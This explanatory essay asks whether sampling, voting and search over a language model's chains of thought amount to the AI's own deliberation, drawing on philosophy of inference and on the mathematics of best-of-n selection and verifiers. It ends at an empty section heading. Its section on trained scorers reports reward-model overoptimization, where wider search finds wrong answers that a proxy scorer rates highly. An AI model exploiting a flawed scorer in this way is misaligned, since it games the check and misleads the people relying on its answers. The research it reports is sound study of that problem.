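# Sampling, voting and search over chains of thought: is the selection an AI agent's own deliberation?

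## How a language model reasons in text, and what an outer program adds

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When a user asks it a hard question, it can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This process is partly random, so two runs on the same question usually produce different chains and sometimes different answers. Developers use this variation by running the model many times on one question. An ordinary computer program outside the model scores the results, counts them or discards most of them until one answer remains. Rejection sampling, best-of-n selection, voting and tree search all work this way. Engineers call these methods "test-time scaling" because they use extra computation when the model answers rather than during training.

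The procedure looks much like a person trying several approaches to a problem and settling on one. Whether the likeness goes deeper depends partly on philosophical questions about what deliberation is and who counts as doing it, and partly on engineering details that the word "reasoning" tends to hide.

### Drawing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns those numbers into probabilities. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I went to the", which could continue with "market", "beach" or many other words. The network outputs the whole list of probabilities, and a small piece of ordinary code, the sampler, picks the next token at random in proportion to them. The sampler adds that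 token to the end of the text and passes the longer text back to the network. This repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, write a single draw as

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far, and $\pi$ is the network's probability distribution over the next token. Each draw therefore depends on all the earlier ones.

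Temperature is a setting that controls how often the sampler strays from the most probable token. If the network gives token $i$ the raw number $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the sampler draws that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidate tokens are "market", "beach" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 gives 82, 15 and 3 percent, and raising it to 1.5 gives 56, 29 and 15. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent and the run becomes repeatable, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Developers usually exclude the least likely tokens as well. Wang and colleagues sample at 0.6, keep only the 20 most probable tokens at each step (a "top-k" limit), and narrow those to the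 smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent ("top-p").

Even a small chance of departing from the most probable token adds up over a long text. If the most probable token has a 99 percent chance at every step of a 300-token chain, only about 5 percent of runs will choose it every time. One departure can also change everything after it, because the network computes every later probability from text that includes it. In an algebra problem about a theatre audience, a chain that begins "let x be the number of adults" will set up different equations from one that begins "let x be the number of children". Both chains may reach the right answer, but one may contain a mistake that the other lacks, so a second run can be worth the extra computation.

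The network computes the same probabilities for the same text, so the randomness comes from the sampler, the code outside the network that selects each token. Even a single chain of thought therefore depends on selections made outside the network. Separate runs are independent because each starts from the question alone, without any text from the others.

### The program around the model

The outer loop is the program that calls the network repeatedly and decides what happens to its output. Each output is a candidate, meaning a whole chain of thought with its answer or, in methods that search step by step, a partial chain. Whatever produces the candidates is the generator, here a language model. A scorer rates them. It may be a simple rule, a program that checks proofs, a second network that developers have trained to grade answers (a reward model), the same network under a different prompt,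 or a person. The selector turns the scores, or a count of the answers, into a choice. Ten lines are enough for a loop that draws, scores and discards:

```
best, best_score = None, -infinity
drawn = 0
while drawn < n:
    candidate = generator.sample(question, temperature=0.6)
    score = scorer(question, candidate)
    if score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score
    # a candidate that does not win is lost here
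    drawn = drawn + 1
return final_answer(best)
```

The fourth line sends the network only the question, so every draw has the same probabilities, regardless of what earlier draws contained. The selector is the line that begins with "if". It compares two numbers and has no access to the text of the candidates. When two candidates tie, the loop keeps the earlier one, only because the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

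Loops like this are much older than language models. Sumers and colleagues describe Soar, an architecture from the 1980s in the tradition of programs that imitate human cognition. In Soar, one set of rules proposes and ranks possible actions, the program takes the best, and another set of rules carries it out. Soar treats a tie as an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it, which is much more than the ten lines above do. Sumers and colleagues liken such rules to a language model, since both define a range of ways to extend or change a given text, and propose putting the model inside the same kind of decision loop.

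The outer program also fixes how many candidates to draw, usually before anything has looked at the question. Wang and colleagues measured how well this works. They ran four models on seven sets of questions and picked the final answer in three ways: by majority vote, by the score of a reward model, and by an ideal judge that never errs. For each of the 84 combinations they found the number of candidates, up to 128, that gave the best overall accuracy, and compared it with the smallest number that did as well as possible on each single question. In 79 combinations the average question needed less than its full allotment, and in 78 of those it needed less than half. (A question that the model always gets wrong counts as needing one draw, since more draws do not help.)

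Their remedy is a small predictor that uses the network's internal state on a question to set the number of candidates before sampling begins. It cut both running time and memory use by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than two percent. So the network's internal state contained information about how much search a question needed, but a separate component extracted and used it.

### Four questions to ask of any such system

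Two products that both advertise "parallel thinking" may have little in common underneath. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What generates the candidates?
2. What scores them?
3. What does the scorer read: the answer only, the whole chain, or a partial chain?
4. What survives of the rejected candidates?

The third question matters because a scorer that reads only answers cannot take into account the reasoning that led to them. The fourth determines whether a failed attempt can influence the final answer. In the ten-line loop, a rejected candidate leaves at most a score that a later candidate had to beat.

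| Method | Generator | Scorer | What the scorer reads | What survives of the rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Language model | A pass-or-fail test, such as a rule or a proof checker | Answer or whole chain | Nothing |
| Best-of-n selection | Language model | A reward model, the same network or a person | Usually the whole chain with its answer | Nothing |
| Self-consistency (voting) | Language model | None; the selector counts matching answers | Final answers only, in the count | Their votes |
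| Beam search | Language model, one step at a time | The network's own probabilities or a trained scorer | Partial chain | Nothing |
| Tree search | Language model, one step at a time | The same network or a trained scorer | Partial chain | A place in the search tree, to which the program can return |
| In-context aggregation | Language model, which then writes a new answer with the candidates in its prompt | Often no separate scorer | Whole chains or answers, as part of the prompt | Whatever the new answer takes over from them |

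### A current example: Deep Think

Google sells a system of this kind, a Gemini mode called Deep Think, which it opened to subscribers of its most expensive Gemini plan in August 2025. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the mode lets Gemini generate many ideas at once and consider them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time", before it arrives at the best one. Google likens this to the way people "explore different angles, weigh potential solutions, and refine a final answer". In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) attributes the benchmark results of the next version, released that December, to the parallel exploration of several hypotheses. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describe the process as "iterative rounds of reasoning" and put the usual wait at a few minutes.

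The newest version is Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, from February 2026, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FutureSearch (2026) reported that a 3.5 version was still not public in August. Google added a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the Gemini app in October, but *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* (Riley, 2026) mentions no Deep Think mode for it.

The gains look large in the results that accompany Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. The mode scores 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 81.5 percent against 14.3 percent on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But these figures don't show how much the parallel search contributed, because Gemini 3 Pro is an older network than the one under Deep Think, and Google also used reinforcement learning to train the mode to use long reasoning.

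Researchers have since built further loops around Deep Think. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used an internal version that explores several branches of a proof at once and combines them, an approach they connect with earlier work on tree search. They added a long series of verification calls at the end, and human experts also checked the results. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematical research agent that uses Deep Think in a cycle of generating, verifying and correcting, with web search to catch invented theorems. Deep Think serves as Aletheia's generator but also contains a search of its own, so the answer to the first of the four questions depends on where one draws the boundary.

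The other three questions are harder to answer for Deep Think. Google's announcement does not identify what rates the ideas or how much of each idea the rater reads. It mentions revising and combining ideas, which suggests that parts of some rejected ideas return to the network as text. If so, the mode would be closer to in-context aggregation than to the ten-line loop, but this is an inference from a product announcement. The answer also matters for the comparison with people, because drawing several samples is enough to explore different angles, but weighing them requires something with access to all the alternatives and the reasons for each at the same time.

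### Who did the choosing?

In a best-of-n system with 64 candidates and a separate reward model as scorer, the language model writes all 64 chains of thought. The reward model rates them, and a line of code keeps the one with the highest rating. The user sees only that chain, which may include options considered and rejected before a conclusion, but contains no trace of the other 63. The language model took no part in choosing among the 64, and no single run of it had access to more than one chain, even though it would be natural to say that the AI considered 64 solutions and chose the best.

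Part of the difficulty is that "the agent" can mean several things. It can mean the network, which is the trained weights and the computation they perform whenever a program calls them. It can mean the conversation, the one continuous text that the model reads and extends. Or it can mean the whole running system, including the outer loop, the scorer and any memory or tools. Sumers and colleagues use "language agent" in this last sense.

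Whether Google's sentence about Gemini considering many ideas together is true depends on whether it describes the whole running system or the conversation. The system needs only some component that compares the ideas, while the claim about the conversation is true only if the ideas end up in one text. Before deciding whose deliberation the comparison is, we need a standard for what counts as deliberation, and it is doubtful that a line of code that finds the larger of two numbers would meet it.

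## What counts as deliberation

Hambly's *Practical Deliberation is Normative* (2025) describes deliberation as "a conscious, voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind", and draws on a definition that many philosophers share. A person can deliberate about what to do, such as which of two jobs to take, or about what to believe, such as whether a proof is correct. Someone who deliberates brings to mind considerations that bear on the question and weighs them. For example, a person choosing a restaurant might weigh the lower price of one against the shorter walk to another.

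People also settle questions without deliberating. A shopper facing a shelf of identical cereal boxes believes there is no reason to prefer any of them, so the shopper has nothing to weigh and just picks. Philosophers call these Buridan cases, after a donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay. A selector can be in a similar position even when its options differ a great deal. When two candidates tie in the ten-line loop of the previous section, the program has only two equal numbers to compare, though the candidates' arguments may have nothing in common.

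Predicting one's own behaviour is also different from deliberating. Someone who has ordered dessert on every earlier visit to a restaurant has good evidence that they will order it tonight, but that evidence is not a reason to order it. If they decided on that basis, they would be treating their choice as if it were not up to them. Someone who meditates in the hope that an answer will occur to them is waiting rather than deliberating, even if a good answer comes.

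The definition doesn't require a search for the best option. Hambly observes that people often settle for one that is good enough, because more thought would take time and effort. But deliberation must involve considerations that the deliberator treats as relevant. Nobody can decide between law school and a job in philosophy by working out what Napoleon would do in their place, unless they think that Napoleon's choice is relevant to theirs.

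It is less clear whether a deliberator needs the concept of a reason. Hambly argues that they do. Suppose a person lists everything that bears on whether they ought to eat at a certain restaurant, then looks for further considerations that bear only on whether to eat there. They will not find any, which suggests that weighing considerations is the same as weighing reasons. Matthew Silverstein disagrees. He argues that people can follow the evidence, with truth as their aim, without thinking of it as a reason to believe anything. Hambly doubts this but grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could weigh degrees of evidential support in this way. That might be enough for a system that answers questions in mathematics or science, and it is less demanding than grasping what one ought to do.

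### Concluding because of the reasons

An account of deliberation also has to connect the conclusion to the considerations. If a person weighs the considerations carefully and then decides by flipping a coin, the weighing has no effect on the outcome. Philosophers have studied this connection most closely in inference, the step from premises to a conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of waking up, recalling that it rained last night, and concluding that the streets are wet. He regards this step as a conscious and voluntary act, even though it is quick and takes little effort.

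One thought can also cause another without being a premise for it. For example, when a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", this may regularly lead him to think about all the suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the suffering from the fun. To separate such cases from inference, Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition: a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He argues that something like this has to be true because reasoning is something people do with an aim, not something "done by sub-personal bits of us". Sub-personal processes, such as the early stages of vision, happen inside a person but aren't something the person does.

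The condition would exclude any selector that only compares numbers. For a language model to meet it, something in the model would have to represent how the steps in the chain of thought support the answer, and produce the answer because of that support. It would not be enough that the steps happen to support the answer.

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) argue that the condition is too demanding even for people. In their example, someone knows that their keys are in the bag or the jacket, knows that the keys aren't in the jacket, and concludes that the keys are in the bag. Suppose this person also needs to believe that the two facts support the conclusion. If that belief works as a third premise, the person needs another belief, that all three premises support the conclusion, and so on without end, a regress Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If the belief isn't a premise,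 it is unclear how it leads the person to the conclusion.

The extra belief also has to be rational. A detective who believes that fingerprints on the weapon support the butler's guilt has presumably inferred this from a general principle about fingerprints, and that inference would require an extra belief of its own. Some philosophers replace the belief with an intuition, which may need no justification. McHugh and Way accept that this helps with the detective, but the role of the intuition remains unexplained, and the view still credits small children and animals with a concept of support that they probably lack. McHugh and Way keep a weaker claim, that people who infer treat their premises as if they supported the conclusion, which they can do without any thought about support.

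In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and calls out "Dada!" The toddler knows who is home, and it is hard to see how they could know this without inferring it. An adult may go to bed wondering whether the forecast will lead a friend to cancel a bike ride, and wake up knowing that it will, having inferred it unconsciously. For Smithies, inference is one kind of basing, the relation that holds whenever someone believes, feels or does something for a reason. A child can choose chocolate ice cream because they like it, without thinking of the liking as a reason.

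Boghossian has since conceded that quick inferences like the one about the wet streets seem to involve no separate state of taking, and Wright (2012) argues for dropping the condition. It looks too strong as a requirement on all inference, but deliberation may be more demanding. A juror who asks whether a witness's poor eyesight undermines the testimony is thinking about evidential support, and Hambly describes deliberators as weighing what they take to be reasons. The toddler example therefore doesn't show that someone could deliberate without meeting the condition.

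The critics don't explain what makes one belief the basis of another either. Smithies borrows a case in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games. His belief about the lettuce causes the second belief but isn't his reason for it. For one belief to be based on another, the first has to cause the second in the right way, but the Taking Condition doesn't specify what that way is, and its critics haven't either.

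### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer part of an answer in *Inferential Transitions*, where they say they think inference depends on rules built into a mind's architecture. A system has such a rule if, whenever it produces a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, it then produces one that fits the "then" part, unless something interferes, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head. The system doesn't have to represent the rule. The transition is an inference if the representations are built from parts, as sentences are, and the rule responds to their logical structure, as in "P; if P then Q; so Q".

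This separates inference from association. People who learn that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But evidence does not break an association between two thoughts, which weakens only when one repeatedly comes up without the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for conscious awareness. This made q easier to process. When the researchers flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned both. Apparently, the participants had inferred q from p without noticing, but had not made the invalid inference from q to p.

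In a richer kind of inference, the thinker is disposed to endorse the step with a thought like "it rained, therefore the streets are wet". A logician who rejects "P; if P then Q; so Q" on theoretical grounds might still make the step automatically without being disposed to endorse it. On this account, neither kind has to be conscious.

The line of code that compares two scores in an outer loop is also a built-in rule. But it responds to numbers, not to the logical structure of the arguments behind them, so it would not count as an inference about which argument is better. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the thinker or only a subsystem follows a built-in rule. This distinction may be minor within one human mind, but it matters more when the rule is in a separate program that a developer can replace without changing the network.

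### Why deliberation has to start somewhere

The selection could be part of someone's deliberation even though nobody deliberates about the comparison when the loop runs. Arpaly and Schroeder argue in *In Praise of Desire* that people can act for reasons without deliberating first. Deliberating is itself something people do for reasons, so if acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, every deliberation would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin.

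Suppose a chess player compares a knight move with a rook move and happens to think about the knight first. She didn't deliberate about which to consider first, and if she had, that deliberation would also have had to begin with some thought. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that appealing to deliberation that someone could have done but didn't runs into similar trouble. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Those processes produce the steps of deliberation itself, which is a valuable tool that people use now and then.

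Richard Holton, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds some merit in the argument but calls it "somewhat inconclusive", since regress arguments are hard to establish and opponents have several replies. A modest version is enough here, namely that every human deliberation contains steps nobody deliberated about, including the ones that bring an idea to mind or let it drop.

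So a selection step can belong to a deliberation even if no one deliberates about that step. But the argument doesn't show that every such step belongs. When the chess player notices that the knight move exposes her queen, the thought comes without her trying, but it responds to the position on the board. If a friend quietly tosses a coin to remove one of her options, no one deliberates about that either, but the removal isn't her doing and doesn't depend on the position.

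### Thinking as generation and selection

Some theories make selection central to human thought. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thinking works by "blind variation and selective retention", much as evolution does. This process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting among the variants, and a way to preserve the ones selected. "Blind" means the thinker produces attempts without knowing which will succeed. The attempts need not be random, so a systematic sweep like a radar beam's also counts. Campbell accepted that people make educated guesses, but he held that the knowledge behind them came from earlier rounds of trial and selection.

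By this description, a thinker and an outer loop are the same general kind of process. The description also fits a population of moths that grows darker over generations as birds eat the pale ones on sooty trees. The moths have variation, selection and retention, but nobody in the process considers anything. Campbell's theory may be right about how people find ideas, but it can't serve as a test for deliberation.

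The selector does more in the model Dennett (1978) proposes in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*. He starts from the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "It takes two to invent anything," one to make up combinations and another to recognise which are valuable. Valéry thought genius lay mostly in the second. In Dennett's model, a person facing an important decision has a generator that produces considerations, partly at random. The person rejects some as irrelevant and reasons with the rest, which explain the decision if the person is reasonable.

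His example is Jones, who is finishing a dissertation on Aristotle and has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks about factors such as salary, students, colleagues and teaching load. She accepts the Swarthmore job by phone on the basis of six considerations, A to F. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh, G, and realises it would have changed her decision. Even someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences might have been unable to predict which considerations would occur to her. But whichever job she had chosen, her decision would have made sense in light of the considerations that did occur to her.

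Chance enters this model before the weighing. Dennett writes that it would be "insane" to want chance to overturn a decision once the reasoning is complete. He does let it settle trivial choices where there is nothing to weigh, such as which of several hundred identical soup cans to take from a shelf. A computer's random number generator, which is deterministic but produces no usable pattern, would work as well in this model as a physically random source, so using one to sample tokens is no obstacle to deliberation.

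Dennett thinks the model also explains why people see their decisions as their own work. They can take credit for a correct long division, but they have a stronger claim to a geometry proof they worked out themselves, even if thousands of schoolchildren found it before them, because they had to recognise which ideas were worth keeping. He adds that people decide when to stop deliberating and which lines of thought to ignore. Jones settled for six considerations, knowing that she could have looked for more. In the ten-line loop, the number of candidates the program draws doesn't depend on what they contain.

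The loop also differs from Jones in what it selects. She selects considerations, which she then weighs together in a single process of reasoning, while the loop selects among finished arguments that already have conclusions. This difference can change the answer. Suppose that A to F favour Swarthmore by 5 points, and that G and another consideration, H, each count 3 points towards Chicago. (G is weaker here than in the original story.) One candidate argument contains A to F and G, and another contains A to F and H. Each favours Swarthmore by 2 points, so the answer is Swarthmore whichever one the loop keeps. With both G and H in mind, Jones would choose Chicago by 1 point.

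A single chain of thought is closer to Dennett's model, because a consideration that the sampler happens to draw early stays in the text and can affect every later step. Selecting among finished arguments can be deliberation too. A judge who reads two briefs and rules for one side can weigh a point in one against a point in the other, which a program that compares two scores cannot do.

### Weighing, basing and ownership

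Three conditions summarize these accounts for comparing methods of selection. None of the philosophers above proposes them as a set.

1. Weighing: something compares considerations for and against the options.
2. Basing: the process reaches its conclusion because of those considerations.
3. Ownership: the weighing is something the agent does, and not something done to the agent's output.

The shopper with the cereal boxes fails the first condition. The toddler at the door probably fails it too, having a reason to think that Dada is home but not weighing it against anything. Weighing in this sense leaves open whether the agent must also explicitly think that one thing supports another, since the dispute over the Taking Condition doesn't settle what deliberation requires.

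The coin-flipper's conclusion lacks basing. One way to check for basing is to change the considerations and see whether the conclusion changes. If Jones would have accepted Swarthmore no matter what she learned about the two jobs, her list of pros and cons probably didn't move her. The check is imperfect, because a conclusion can depend on a consideration through a freak causal chain, as with the wilted lettuce, and because removing one consideration makes no difference when several would each have been enough alone.

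Ownership requires that the deliberation be the agent's own. Suppose a poet writes five versions of a poem and sends them all to an editor, who compares them line by line and prints the fourth. The editor weighs the versions and chooses on that basis, so the deliberation is the editor's, and the poet only supplied the options. The ownership condition partly replaces "voluntary" in the usual definition, and whether it is met depends on which agent is meant. A separate reward model may be part of the whole running system, but it is in the editor's position relative to the network that wrote the candidates.

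### If deliberation must be conscious

The three conditions omit one part of the definition, that deliberation is conscious. If consciousness were required, a system without it would not deliberate, however well it weighed its options and whatever scorer or selector it used. Even a conscious network might not deliberate over its own candidates, since a separate program might do all the selecting.

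People can infer without deliberating, so the evidence that they infer unconsciously doesn't remove the requirement. But it does show that a process can respond to reasons without being conscious, which makes it worth looking for weighing and basing in a machine. AI researchers already use the word "deliberation" without first settling the question of consciousness. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) applies it to language models that talk to each other before they answer, and reports that such exchanges among three small models from different companies improved their collective judgement beyond what pooling their answers could achieve. Deliberation in this sense is distinct from combining answers, but it need not involve any experience.

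The remaining question is which selections made by sampling, voting and search meet the three conditions, assuming that the system either can deliberate without being conscious or has whatever consciousness deliberation requires. Someone who thinks that deliberation must be conscious, and that no current AI system is, can still use the answer to see how much of the structure of deliberation each method has.

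## Rejection sampling and best-of-n selection

Rejection sampling and best-of-n selection are among the simplest outer loops. In both, the program scores each candidate separately, keeps it or throws it away, and never puts the text of two candidates together. Because these methods are so simple, we can calculate what the selector contributes before asking whether any of it amounts to weighing.

### Drawing until a candidate passes

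Rejection sampling is a general method in statistics for turning samples from one probability distribution into samples from another. Suppose a language model writes candidate $y$ in response to question $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The program keeps each candidate with some acceptance probability $A(y)$, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The chance that any one draw survives is

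$$s = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,A(y)$$

so the program needs $1/s$ draws on average, and it eventually returns candidate $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,A(y)}{s}$$

A developer can choose $A$ so that the output follows almost any target distribution $q$. The developer finds a number $M$ large enough that $q(y)$ never exceeds $M\,\pi(y \mid x)$, and then accepts $y$ with probability $q(y)/(M\,\pi(y \mid x))$. The expected number of draws is then $M$, which is large when $q$ gives high probability to texts that the model rarely writes.

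Loops around language models usually apply a pass-or-fail test, so $A(y)$ is either 1 or 0. The output then follows the model's distribution conditioned on passing, which means passing candidates keep their relative odds. If the model writes one valid proof three times as often as another, a rejection sampler with a perfect proof checker also returns it three times as often. When 10 percent of candidates pass, the program needs 10 draws on average, but about one time in eight it needs more than 20.

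The draws are independent, so a chain that passes after 40 failures comes from the same distribution as one that passes on the first attempt. The failures don't inform later draws, whereas a mathematician who has failed 40 times has usually learned something about the problem.

Best-of-n selection draws a fixed number $n$ of candidates, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The ten-line loop in the first section does this. Unlike a rejection sampler, it always stops after $n$ draws and returns a candidate, even if every candidate is bad. The names overlap in the literature. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n.

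The output of best-of-n also has an exact distribution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive for the case where no two candidates have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, so the program returns $y$ with probability

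$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

### How the checker limits the result

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 10 percent of its draws, and a checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The chance that 20 draws contain at least one right answer, which researchers call the coverage, is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. If the draws do contain a right answer, the checker will find it.

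Now suppose the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 draws are right and 900 are wrong, it accepts 90 of each, so an accepted answer is right only half the time. More draws don't help, because they add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let $a$ be the chance that a draw is both right and accepted, and $s$ the chance that the checker accepts it at all. If the program draws $N$ candidates and returns a random one of those that passed, it succeeds with probability

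$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.09 and $s$ is 0.18. The ratio $a/s$ is the ceiling that no number of draws can exceed.

| Candidates drawn | Success with a perfect checker | Success with the imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

To raise the ceiling to 90 percent, a developer would have to cut the checker's rate of wrong acceptances from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. The ceiling also drops as questions get harder. If the model is right only once in 100 draws, about 8 percent of the answers the original checker accepts are right. The formula counts a run as a failure if no candidate passes, but many real loops return a candidate anyway. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) includes a term for that case, but the term adds little here because only about 1 in 80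 rejected candidates is right.

Using more checkers may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, got past at least six of the eight language models used as judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, which happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

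The 10 percent in the example is the success rate on one question. An average over many questions can give a misleading estimate of how much repeated attempts help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH collection in 27 percent of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. According to Iyengar, the actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

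### Measuring what selection adds

Selection makes some outputs more likely and others less so. The usual measure of the total change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the candidates the program returns, of

$$\log \frac{\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Zero bits means selection made no difference, and one bit means selection made the returned candidates twice as likely, on a geometric average, as they were in a single draw.

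The KL divergence of best-of-n's output distribution from the model's original distribution is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using the natural logarithm. For 16 candidates, this bound is 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. It rises to 4.6 bits for 64 candidates and 8.6 bits for 1,024.

The expression follows from replacing each candidate's score with its rank $u$, the probability that a single draw from the model scores lower. A single draw's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, while the rank of the winner of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. Over winners, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so $\log(n u^{n-1})$ averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This result depends only on $n$, so it is the same for every question, model and scorer.

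Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression, which researchers had long treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. They illustrate the gap with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. The divergence in this case therefore never exceeds one bit, however large $n$ becomes. The bound is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same thing twice in $n$ draws. That is usually true of long chains of thought but not of their final answers, since many chains may reach the same one.

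By these numbers, the generator seems to deserve nearly all the credit. If each token of a 300-token chain carries half a bit of randomness, the whole chain carries 150 bits, and choosing the best of 16 adds at most 2.65. The formula for $\pi^{(n)}$ also implies that best-of-n can make a candidate at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw, so selection can't supply an idea that the generator never has. If the model finds the key idea once in 10,000 attempts, the best of 16 will contain it at most 16 times in 10,000, even with a perfect scorer.

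But bits measure how improbable a choice was, not how much depended on it. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. With 16 draws and a perfect scorer, its accuracy rises from 50 percent to more than 99.99 percent, though the distribution of its answers shifts by just under one bit. A jury choosing between two equally likely verdicts also contributes one bit.

The measure also doesn't depend on why the selector chose a candidate. A selector that keeps whichever candidate comes last in alphabetical order moves the distribution as far as one that keeps the soundest argument. The bound therefore limits how far a selector can move the distribution, but it doesn't show whether the generator or the selector did the thinking.

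### Trained scorers and their limits

A proof checker can test a formal proof, but few questions have such a reliable test. For the rest, developers train a network to predict which candidate answers are good. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this at OpenAI with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 primary-school word problems. They first trained a generator, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. A second network, the verifier, learned to predict those labels from the problem and the solution. On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the program returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

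When Cobbe and colleagues drew more than 400 solutions per problem, the results got worse. They suggest that a wider search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. If the verifier were checking the mathematics thoroughly, a small one should do poorly on a large model's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

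Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far selection can lag behind generation. With 100 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent of a sample of MATH problems, and with 10,000 samples this rose to 98.44 percent. Their selection methods used a reward model, a count of answers or both, and the best of them selected a right answer for only 40.50 percent of the problems with 100 samples and 41.41 percent with 10,000.

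Programming tasks gave a better result because a program can run the code and test it. On a set of real software problems, the share solved rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. But the tests for 11.3 percent of those problems gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a separate set of competition problems, solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked.

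A scorer can also make the output worse when the program searches too hard. Gao and colleagues studied this with a large reward model that stood in for human judgement, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, and then selected candidates by the proxy's score. As $n$ grew, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

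$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted it to experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In this experiment, the "true" standard was itself a network, so the curve shows how one model's judgement departs from another's and may not match the way a reward model departs from people.

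More training data buys a better scorer only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, drawing up to 8,192 candidates per question. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40 percent. Their fit is excellent, although a curve that grows with $\log M$ itself fits almost as well. The formula also suggests how far to search, since beyond a divergence of about $\log M$ the scorer has no more information to give.

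### Only the top of the ranking matters

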